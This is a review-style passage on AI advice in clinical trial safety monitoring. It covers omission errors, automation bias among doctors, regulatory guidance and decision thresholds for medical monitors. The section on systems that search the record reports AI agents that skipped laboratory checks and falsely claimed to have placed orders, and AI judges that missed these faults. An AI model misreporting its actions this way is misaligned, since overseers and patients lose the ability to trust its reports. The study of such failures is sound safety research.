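Even when a model has enough information, it can leave an important action out of its advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and had three doctors rate the benefit or harm of each of the 4,249 plausible actions. They have since updated the study with models from 2026.

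Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst model's advice. Clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before answering had the lowest error rates.

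Some of these omissions are less alarming than they sound. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. But follow-up is a large part of safety monitoring. If an AI system advises withholding the drug from the man with a raised ALT but doesn't mention repeating his liver tests within 72 hours, its advice is unsafe even though everything it wrote is correct. Wu and colleagues also added details to cases that lacked them, so the study measures incomplete advice rather than the effect of incomplete records.

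A second AI system may miss what the first left out. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI judge on 500 pairs of clinical notes. In each pair, one note was complete and the other had a single error, either an omission, such as a missing drug allergy, or something added or altered. Each judge received the transcript of the consultation and scored both notes. Guessing would identify the faulty note in 50% of pairs. The judges scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing.

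Better wording, repeated votes and automatic rewriting of the prompt did not produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues had more success when the AI system first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked the note for each one.

| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
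| Listing and checking facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note, but the separate steps identify the missing fact and how serious its absence is. Both methods missed more than half of the omissions. Fox and colleagues built their test notes by listing facts in a similar way, which could favour these methods, and they use an AI judge in their own commercial service. A simpler fact-checking method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well, which suggests that the benefit does come from listing facts.

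This method should suit case narratives because a sponsor knows in advance most of what they should contain, including the onset date, dose, other medicines, test results and outcome. For the arthritis patient, comparing a draft narrative with its sources could reveal that the draft had left out the antibiotic from her dentist, but only once the sponsor had received the hospital notes. The comparison cannot find a fact that is missing from both the narrative and its sources.

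Having a second model rewrite the advice may work better than having it look for faults, because a model that writes its own plan can add a blood test without first noticing that the original advice left it out. Wu and colleagues tested teams in which one model revised or combined other models' recommendations. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, as long as the final reviewer was a strong model.

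### Systems that search the record themselves

An AI system with access to the health record could look up a missing result instead of guessing it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), a study from November, shows that access does not guarantee that it will. Two AI agents, built on models that anyone can download, worked through 315 tasks in a simulated hospital record, such as checking a patient's potassium and ordering replacement potassium if it was low. Each agent did every task twice, for a total of 1,260 runs.

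In a quarter of the runs, the agent broke at least one of Ghafouri's safety rules. The most common problems were skipped laboratory checks, incorrect orders and false claims to have placed an order. In nine of the 587 runs that the benchmark's own grader passed, the agent was right to place no order, but only by luck, because it had never retrieved the laboratory result that justified the decision.

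Ghafouri then took 38 correct runs and deleted the laboratory check from each, leaving the order and the final answer unchanged. The benchmark's grader passed all 38. AI judges given only the final answer could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe. Judges given the agent's searches and the results the record returned flagged 95% of the runs with a deleted check. A simple rule-based program flagged all of them.

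The judges' performance depended much more on what they could see than on how Ghafouri instructed them. Also showing them the agent's written reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at spotting misreported clinical values. A log of which records the system opened and what it found there is therefore likely to be more useful to a medical monitor than a fluent explanation.

Together, the rule-based program and a majority vote of six AI judges caught 97% of the inserted errors. But if only 1% of runs contained an error, three quarters of the best judge's warnings would be false alarms. The tasks were short, and each faulty run contained a single inserted error. A search of a trial sponsor's systems would be more complicated, because some results are held at hospitals, where the software cannot reach them, and others are hidden to keep the trial blinded.

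### Likely causes

The best-tested explanation is that missing information leaves nothing in the text for a model to respond to. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 study outside medicine in which models found insertions in a document much more easily than deletions. Putting a marker at each deletion restored much of the lost accuracy.

In structured trial data, the standard codes for missing values could serve as such markers if the export keeps them. This would not work for a free-text hospital letter, because nobody knows in advance where the gap is. None of the studies described here tried markers on trial records, but the idea seems easy to test.

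Other explanations concern training. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from questions that have an answer and get little practice at declining to answer. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation will favour plausible values over unlikely ones. Both ideas fit the results, but neither study tested them. A direct test would train two identical models, except that one would also be given many unanswerable cases and rewarded for declining to answer them.

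In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) compared a small model before and after extra medical training. They gave it cases in which the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, such as a patient who denied drinking despite blood tests that pointed to alcohol. The original model abandoned 27% of its correct judgements, and the medically trained version abandoned 50%. The experiment tested contradictory rather than missing information, and it does not identify which part of the training caused the decline. Ghafouri found something similar in MedGemma, a medical model that missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size caught all nine. A sponsor should not assume that a model sold for medical use will be more careful.

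### Artificial gaps and newer models

Deleting facts from a case is an artificial way to create missing information. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages. In 24, the cut fell in the middle of a word, 14 could still be answered, and 7 asked for something other than a clinical decision, such as rewriting a text. When Afrasyab counted only replies to clinical questions with a real gap, the failure rate, as scored by AI judges, was 21%, compared with 24% for the whole sample, so the faulty cuts do not explain the result.

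Real gaps could be harder to notice than these. A well-written letter that never mentions bilirubin looks finished, unlike a message that stops in the middle of a word. But real records often contain clues that a deletion would remove. Fox and colleagues mapped the facts in their clinical notes and found 32% of them in more than one place, so a careful reader can sometimes recover what one section leaves out. Tests that delete evidence at random also do not reproduce the pattern of gaps in a trial, where the participants with the least complete files may be the ones just taken to an unfamiliar hospital.

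Newer models may well do better than the ones in these studies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released stronger models, and extra reasoning helps with some tasks. Step-by-step prompting alone raised GPT-5.2's correct refusals in ClinDet-Bench from 11% to 57%. The single prompt that Fox and colleagues used to find omissions became useful only when the model could reason before answering.

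Newer models are not always more careful, however. GPT-5 declined to answer half as often as GPT-4o when the correct exam answer was missing, even though it answered more of the complete questions correctly. A model's ranking also depends on what information is missing. In Afrasyab's study, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most careful of the four models in conversation and the least careful when the correct exam answer was missing, and the opposite was true of Gemini 3.5 Flash. A sponsor that changes its model therefore needs to repeat its own tests, using some reports with gaps that should change the recommendation and some with gaps that should not.

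## Whether human review catches the error

People often defend AI in safety monitoring by arguing that a physician reviews every recommendation and will therefore catch errors caused by missing information. This argument holds only if the physician has the missing fact, notices that the recommendation ignores it, has time to investigate, is not swayed by the recommendation, and can overrule it.

The first premise is stronger than the argument needs, because a monitor who notices that a bilirubin result is missing can ask for it without knowing its value. The other four must all hold. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the review would catch about 66% of the errors. In practice the premises are not independent, since a rushed reviewer is probably also easier to sway.

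### What the reviewer can see

A doctor at the bedside can check AI advice against the patient, but a medical monitor often reads the same database as the AI system. In the arthritis case, neither the monitor nor the AI system would have known about the dentist's antibiotic until the hospital notes arrived, and blinding would have hidden the treatment code from both. The monitor can telephone the site but would need a reason to call.

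A gap is also harder to notice once an AI system has written the summary. On a report form, a missing date is an empty box. If the system writes that a rash "developed during treatment", the reader sees no empty box, even though nobody knows when the rash began.

Experiments on doctors barely test this premise. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomized studies have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than consultations in which the doctor must gather information. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their cases took information gathering for granted.

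One doctor in their trial caught an AI error. The system wrote that a patient had a fever, and the doctor objected that the case description did not mention one. The description gave a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), so the doctor could check the claim. If nobody had taken the patient's temperature, the doctor would have had to notice that the measurement was missing.

Some failures are hard to recognize one case at a time. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital whose AI system leaves information out of three kinds of document whenever the input is too long. Reviewers flag only a few omissions in each kind, and the common cause becomes clear only when someone pools the reports. A medical monitor who corrects one narrative at a time could miss a similar pattern.

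### Time to look

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent about 11 minutes on each case on average. At that rate, reviewing forty adverse events would take more than seven hours, not counting time spent waiting for sites to answer queries. AI advice does not always save time. In an earlier trial of treatment decisions, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer.

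*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. A fact held in another hospital's records is especially hard to verify.

Smaller safety teams may make this worse. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brings together experts from regulators, companies and universities. RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* reports that CIOMS expects companies to rely less on teams of drug-safety professionals as AI takes over some of their tasks. CIOMS also wants humans to oversee that AI. A smaller team could do this by concentrating on the riskier outputs, but then a physician would no longer review every recommendation.

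### When the advice is wrong

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether wrong advice sways doctors. The 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

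Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors who received errors in half of their recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group that received some faulty advice. Because half of that group's recommendations were sound, the faulty ones probably had a larger effect than these averages suggest.

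This is good evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of advice, over other available evidence. But both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than without AI.

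Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

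Researchers planted the errors in these studies, and such errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system's own mistakes. In that study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own.

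The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look. How the doctors used the advice depended strongly on whether they thought at least one citation supported it.

| Situation | Doctor thought a citation supported the AI's answer | Doctor thought no citation supported it |
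|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row includes only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the citations, so those already leaning towards the AI's answer may have been more inclined to see support in its sources. The result is still worrying for safety review, because a citation can support a medical rule without filling a gap in the patient's record. An AI system could accurately cite the FDA's criteria for stopping a drug after a liver injury and apply them to a man whose bilirubin nobody has measured.

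### The evidence that AI advice helps

In most of these experiments, doctors did better with AI than without it. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI system's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it before scored 85% on average. Those who saw it after scored 75% using only conventional resources, such as medical search tools, and 82% once they had seen the AI's opinion. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant gain from ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to a system that compared the doctor's reasoning with its own and listed the disagreements.

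Most of the changes were improvements. In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. *AI Consilium* also cites a meta-analysis in which doctors with language models did better on average than those without on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the effect varied, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) provides the most reassuring evidence on whether reviewers catch wrong AI advice. In a randomized crossover trial, pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting it harmed the pathologist's accuracy in only 12 of those. The pathologists could check each prediction against the tissue images the AI had used.

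How much doctors reading incomplete files benefit from AI advice depends on how often the AI is right. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who had been wrong switched to correct advice 64% of the time, and doctors who had been right abandoned their answer 35% of the time when the advice was wrong. Suppose another group switched at the same rates and was right 71% of the time without help, with errors unrelated to the AI's. The AI would then have to be right more than about 57% of the time to correct more answers than it made wrong.

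With a plain prompt, the eight models in ClinDet-Bench, which tests incomplete cases, were right only 44% of the time when the missing information mattered. This comparison is rough because the tasks and readers differ, but it shows how advice that helps doctors with complete cases could make them worse at incomplete ones.

### Does it help to judge the case first?

Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first opinion or figure one meets. Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from an obvious precaution against it, having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's advice. Doctors who saw the advice first did better by 3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

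This result counts against a rule that the human should always answer first. But the AI scored 87% alone, so relying on it usually helped. The trial did not test which order protects doctors better when the advice is wrong. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted.

The AI can also anchor on the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The researchers had told the AI to ignore the doctor's input, but it sometimes didn't.

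*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the danger that a model will incorporate a clinician's view and present it as independent analysis. In the breathless man's case, the site doctor had written "probable chest infection" in the note. If the AI system repeated that diagnosis, the medical monitor might count two opinions in favour of infection when there was only one.

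### Explanations and confidence signals

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either no AI advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
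|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% for the first |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When the AI's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that same diagnosis at least twice as often after seeing a list of five possibilities as after seeing a single answer, even though a list seems more cautious. Some radiologists may have made the same mistake on their own, and the AI's errors also differed between formats.

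Step-by-step reasoning worked best, perhaps because the radiologists could compare each step with the scan. That comparison would not help a monitor whose file lacks the relevant result. *AI Consilium* also summarizes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Showing how reliable a recommendation is may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI access to advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

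The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the signals together, so it does not show which one helped. A traffic light might be less useful for an incomplete safety report, because the three rating models would all read the same incomplete report. In the experiments on clinical notes, AI judges were also much worse at detecting omissions than added errors. A green light could then make a reviewer less likely to look for the missing result.

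### False alarms and false reassurance

Suppose an AI system wrongly advises withholding the drug from the man with raised liver enzymes, and the reviewer agrees. The patient misses some doses, but the site repeats his blood tests and probably discovers the mistake. If the system wrongly advises that he needs no action and the reviewer agrees, nobody orders the tests that would reveal the error.

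False alarms can interrupt effective treatment, and a monitor who has dismissed dozens of them may dismiss a real alarm. But human reviewers are much better placed to catch false alarms than missed problems, because each false alarm comes with a request to act.

Human review can correct only the recommendations that reviewers see. For example, an AI system might sort 1,000 reports, of which 20 need urgent action, and flag 60, including 16 of the urgent ones. A medical monitor who reviews only the flagged reports, and makes no mistakes, will reject all 44 false alarms but miss the other four urgent cases.

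Most of the experiments counted right and wrong diagnoses, so they don't show which kind of error doctors accept more readily. They also tested doctors making diagnoses, whereas a medical monitor reads reports from a distance and often cannot examine the evidence.

The MARCA study, in which a junior assessor scored safety reports with AI help, was more similar to this work. When the assessor and the experts disagreed over "possible" and "doubtful", the assessor more often chose "doubtful", the more reassuring label. The study does not show whether the AI's output was the reason.

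### The power to overrule

In the experiments, doctors only had to submit a different answer to reject the AI's advice. But a medical monitor who disagrees with a recommendation to continue enrolment has to persuade colleagues to pause it. Rejecting reassuring advice also creates work, because someone has to query the site, arrange a test or delay a dose.

Staff in Rennes could have delayed Monday's doses but followed the schedule, which shows that the authority to delay is not enough if nobody expects staff to use it. An AI recommendation to continue would have given them another reason to keep to the schedule.

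### What the FDA means by "context of use"

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is the FDA's draft framework for judging whether an AI model is trustworthy enough for a particular job. It covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA counts some actions by sponsors as regulatory decisions, including those they take under the rules for trials of unapproved drugs. A system that suggests whether to send an expedited safety report therefore seems to fall within the framework's scope.

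The framework excludes AI that only makes operations more efficient and does not affect patient safety or the reliability of study results. A sponsor should be careful about treating a tool that drafts case narratives as exempt, because an omission from a narrative can affect a safety decision.

The FDA defines the central term, "context of use", as an AI model's specific role and scope in answering a question. The term does not cover the facts of an individual case, so a sponsor can define an AI system's job precisely and still give it a file with no bilirubin result.

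In the FDA's hypothetical example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The model's context of use is to sort participants by risk, and its output alone would determine who stays.

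The FDA judges the risk of using a model by model influence (how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious a wrong decision could be). Both are high here. A false reassurance could leave someone to have a life-threatening reaction at home.

In another example, an AI system checks how full drug vials are. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

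A sponsor could convincingly argue that a physician's review reduces an AI system's influence in the same way if the physician obtained separate evidence, for example by calling the site or checking the hospital record. Rereading the same incomplete file is much weaker protection than measuring the vials.

If a person is part of the process, the FDA asks sponsors to evaluate how well the person and the AI work together, not only how well the model works alone. A sponsor could do this by giving medical monitors incomplete cases, some with sound AI recommendations and some with unsound ones, and assessing their decisions.

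### Missing data, responsibility and the draft's status

The FDA asks sponsors to develop and test models with accurate, complete and traceable data, and to describe each model's limitations and how they estimated the uncertainty of its predictions. These recommendations could expose a model that performs badly on incomplete records, but they don't specify what a model should do when one participant's result is missing.

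The draft is clearer about responsibility. Any use of AI must comply with existing clinical trial regulations. A footnote about monitoring marketed drugs adds that sponsors remain responsible for their legal duties, including safety reporting, "regardless of the technology utilized".

These recommendations were not binding, and in March 2026 the FDA's page for the draft guidance was labeled "Not for implementation". In May, the agency's publication list, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still showed the January 2025 document and no final version. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that departures of senior officials had created uncertainty about the agency's AI plans. In November, FDA (2026) described advancing a regulatory framework as a key priority. The agency now calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive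 order, so a later version of the guidance may have a different title.

### The joint principles and the CIOMS report

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten shared principles, listed in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The agencies call for a clear context of use, meaning the AI's role and scope. In Principle 8, they call for tests of "the complete system including human-AI interactions", so both recognize that a model's accuracy alone is not enough.

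Other principles call for records of data sources and processing, and for plain-language information about a system's limitations and underlying data. This information would help a medical monitor learn, for instance, that a system never receives hospital records. But the principles contain no rule for missing facts in an individual case and do not assign responsibility for a wrong decision. Bleifer (2026) points out in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that they are also not formal guidance for industry.

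CIOMS published its final report, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, on 4 December 2025. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drug safety, especially after a drug reaches the market. The abstract compares AI systems with medicines, which need approved uses, doses, known side effects and warnings. A warning for a case-review system could be that it cannot distinguish a test nobody performed from a result that has not arrived.

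CIOMS makes human oversight one of its guiding principles and links it to accountability. The amount and type of oversight should depend on the risk. RAPS distinguishes a human in the loop, who reaches a decision together with the machine, from a human on the loop, who checks the machine's decision or result. Minutes of a June 2025 meeting of the working group (CIOMS (2025)) include a third form, "in-command", and a call for "calibrated" oversight.

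A monitor who works through each case with the AI system has some chance of noticing that the bilirubin result is missing, but one who checks only the system's alerts would never see the case if the system had classified it as needing no action. A sponsor could describe either arrangement as human oversight, although they offer different protection against false reassurance.

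## How a medical monitor should weigh a recommendation

When a medical monitor reviews an AI recommendation, the most useful thing to look for is a missing fact that would change the right action. The monitor can do this in seven steps:

1. Write down a first judgement before reading the advice.
2. Find out which records the system received, and their data cut-off.
3. List the missing facts that could reverse the advice.
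4. Check whether the recommended action would still be right under each possibility.
5. Take any protective step that cannot wait.
6. Obtain the missing item that is most likely to change the decision.
7. Decide, escalate the case if necessary, and record the reasons.

If a participant may be in immediate danger, the monitor should act to protect them first and do the rest afterwards.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, in trials or elsewhere. Experiments support some of the steps, but none of those experiments were done in running trials. The other steps are reasoned proposals.

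| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| First judgement | Experiments with doctors, with mixed results |
| Records and data cut-off | Tests in which AI judges did better when they saw what an AI agent had retrieved; FDA advice on software for patient care |
| Facts that could reverse the advice | Tests in which AI systems found more omissions by listing facts first; no tests with medical monitors |
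| Whether the action survives | Logic, provided that the rules and the recorded data are correct |
| Urgent protection | Reasoning, and the experience of trials such as the one in Rennes |
| Most useful missing item | Decision theory, which doctors have applied to diagnosis since the 1970s |
| Decision, escalation and record | Reasoning |

### Judging the case before reading the advice

Everett and colleagues found that judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation does not make doctors more accurate on average. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors often gave up a correct first answer when the AI contradicted it. But both studies used cases that contained the necessary facts. When the file is incomplete, judging first can help a monitor notice what is missing, because someone who has just read "no safety concern" is less likely to ask about a missing bilirubin result.

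The monitor needs to write only two lines, one giving a provisional action and the other giving the fact they would most like to know. If the advice ignores that fact, the monitor has a specific reason to question it. This adds little time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who made their own judgment first took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference was about a minute and a half.

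The monitor should keep this judgement out of the prompt. *Clinician input steers AI* tested 21 model configurations on 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's opinion. A misleading opinion lowered the models' chance of including the correct diagnosis by 5 percentage points on average, and by 30 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

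Withholding the opinion gives up a benefit, since an expert's opinion raised the share of outputs with the correct diagnosis by 20 percentage points. Part of that gain came from repetition, because the expert's list already contained the answer. To get this benefit, a monitor can save the system's independent output and then run the case again with the opinion included. In the same study, telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to misleading opinions.

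The site's own diagnosis can have the same effect. For the breathless man, the monitor could run the AI again on a copy of the note without "probable chest infection". If the advice changes, it depended on the site doctor's opinion more than on the scan.

### Finding out what the system received

A recommendation dated Wednesday may use data exported on Monday. The monitor needs the data cut-off, the list of records the system opened, and the queries that were still unanswered at the time.

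FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that software show its user what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values, and explain which inputs it needs and how to obtain them. The guidance is not binding and concerns whether software for patient care counts as a medical device, so it does not govern trial monitoring itself. But a medical monitor needs the same information as a treating doctor, and probably more, because the monitor cannot examine the patient.

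The five layers of context can serve as a checklist for what is missing. For each gap, the monitor should write down the value that would reverse the advice, who has it and how soon it could arrive. The monitor can leave out any gap that could not reverse the advice. If the available information is enough to determine the action, the monitor can take it without waiting for the missing items.

Many gaps in the information will leave it unclear what the monitor should do. The monitor then has to consider how likely each possibility is and how much harm a mistake would do.

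### How a gap can reverse the decision

Suppose an AI system reviews 1,000 reports, and the drug is harming the participant in 200 of them. All the figures here are invented. The system raises a false alarm in 160 (20%) of the other 800 cases and gives a reassuring output in the remaining 640. It detects 90% of the real harms when records are complete, but only 50% when an important result is missing.

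| | Complete records | Important result missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring outputs | 660 | 740 |
| Real harms among them | 20 (3%) | 100 (13.5%) |
| Alarms | 340 | 260 |
| Real harms among them | 180 (53%) | 100 (38%) |

The chance of harm is more than four times as high when the result is missing, even if "no safety concern" appears in both columns.

Suppose that missing a real harm is nine times as bad as pausing a participant's treatment needlessly. Pausing treatment in all 740 reassuring cases with a missing result would prevent 100 missed harms, which are as bad as 900 needless pauses, but would cause only 640 needless pauses. Pausing is therefore the better policy. With complete records, pausing would prevent only 20 missed harms, equivalent to 180 needless pauses, and would still cause 640, so treatment should continue.

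The same comparison gives a general threshold:

chance of harm above which to pause = cost of a needless pause ÷ (cost of a needless pause + cost of a missed harm)

Here the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. A 3% chance of harm is below that and a 13.5% chance is above it, so the missing result reverses the decision. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version of this reasoning, in which Pauker and Kassirer looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good.

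The monitor needs to calculate the chance of harm after an alarm separately. It is 53% with complete records and 38% when the result is missing, so pausing is right in both cases. In this example, the missing result affects the decision only when the system raises no alarm.

The reassurance justifies continuing only if the system detects more than about 64% of real harms. A vendor's overall detection rate may not show whether the system does so when reports are incomplete. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with complex cases in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. From the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, they estimated that an AI system's advice was better overall than the doctors' decisions, but that this advantage disappeared among patients with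 abnormal results in several organ systems. A sponsor should therefore measure detection separately on reports with the kinds of missing information it expects.

The result also depends on how common real harm is. If it occurred in 10% of the reports instead of 20%, the chance of harm after a reassuring output with a missing result would be 6.5%, and treatment should continue. The decision changes when harm occurs in about 15% of reports. Participants with incomplete files may be sicker than others, so an average rate could be too low for them.

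### Choosing the threshold

The nine-to-one ratio is a value judgement that cannot be derived from data. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no consensus on how best to set such a threshold, which varies with the patient's condition and with how clinicians and informed patients weigh the risks. In a trial for people with an otherwise untreatable cancer, a needless pause could do much more harm. If missing a harm were only four times as bad as a needless pause, the threshold would be 20%, and treatment should continue at 13.5%.

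*How do physicians decide to treat* points out that doctors often make this trade-off intuitively. An explicit ratio is still useful because colleagues can argue about it. The sponsor and the investigators could agree on a rough range before the trial starts, when nobody is under pressure to keep a particular participant on treatment.

A threshold can also apply to decisions other than treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives the example of referring a patient to a higher level of care. A medical monitor also has several possible actions, and the less burdensome ones are worth taking even when harm is less likely. The ratios below are again invented.

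| Action | Cost of a missed harm, compared with taking the action needlessly | Take it when the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone the site | 99 times | 1% |
| Withhold the next dose | 19 times | 5% |
| Pause treatment until a full review | 9 times | 10% |
| Take the participant off the drug permanently | 3 times | 25% |

At a 3% chance of harm, the monitor should call the site but need not withhold a dose. At 13.5%, the monitor should advise pausing treatment but not ending it. A monitor who considers only "continue" and "stop" overlooks these intermediate choices, and an AI system that offers only those two omits them.

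### When more information is worth waiting for

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer added two more thresholds for when an imperfect test is available. The test is worth doing only between the two. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should decide not to treat without testing first, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without waiting for the test.

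Suppose the monitor can ask a liver specialist to review a case. The specialist recognizes 90% of real harms and raises false alarms in 20% of harmless cases, and the specialist's errors are unrelated to the AI system's. If the monitor pauses at a 10% chance of harm, the specialist's opinion could change the decision when the chance before the review is between about 2.4% and 47%.

| Output already received | Chance of harm now | After a reassuring opinion | After a worrying opinion | Could the opinion change the decision? |
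|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, complete records | 3% | 0.4% | 12% | Yes |
| Reassuring, result missing | 13.5% | 2% | 41% | Yes |
| Alarm, result missing | 38% | 7% | 74% | Yes |
| Alarm, complete records | 53% | 12% | 84% | No |

In the last row, even a reassuring opinion leaves the chance of harm above 10%, so the monitor should not delay the pause to get one. The specialist might still help the participant's doctors choose a treatment.

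The value of the specialist's opinion differs greatly between the first two rows. For the 740 reassuring outputs with a missing result, the best policy without the specialist is to pause every time, which causes 640 needless pauses. With the specialist, the monitor would miss 10 harms and pause 128 harmless cases. Together, these errors are as bad as 218 needless pauses, 422 fewer than without the specialist. For the 660 with complete records, the opinion would reduce the equivalent number of needless pauses only from 180 to 146. A busy specialist should therefore review the incomplete cases first.

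These savings assume that the opinion is immediate and free. The monitor also has to decide what to do for the participant while waiting for it. If the next infusion is in three weeks and the opinion will take two days, the monitor can wait without changing the dosing. If the next dose is in an hour, waiting without changing the schedule means giving the dose before the opinion arrives, as happened in Rennes.

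The monitor usually withholds the dose while someone obtains the missing information, as long as the participant can safely miss a dose. Some drugs, including many that prevent seizures, are dangerous to stop suddenly. For those, the monitor may need to keep the participant on the drug under close observation or ask the site to reduce the dose gradually.

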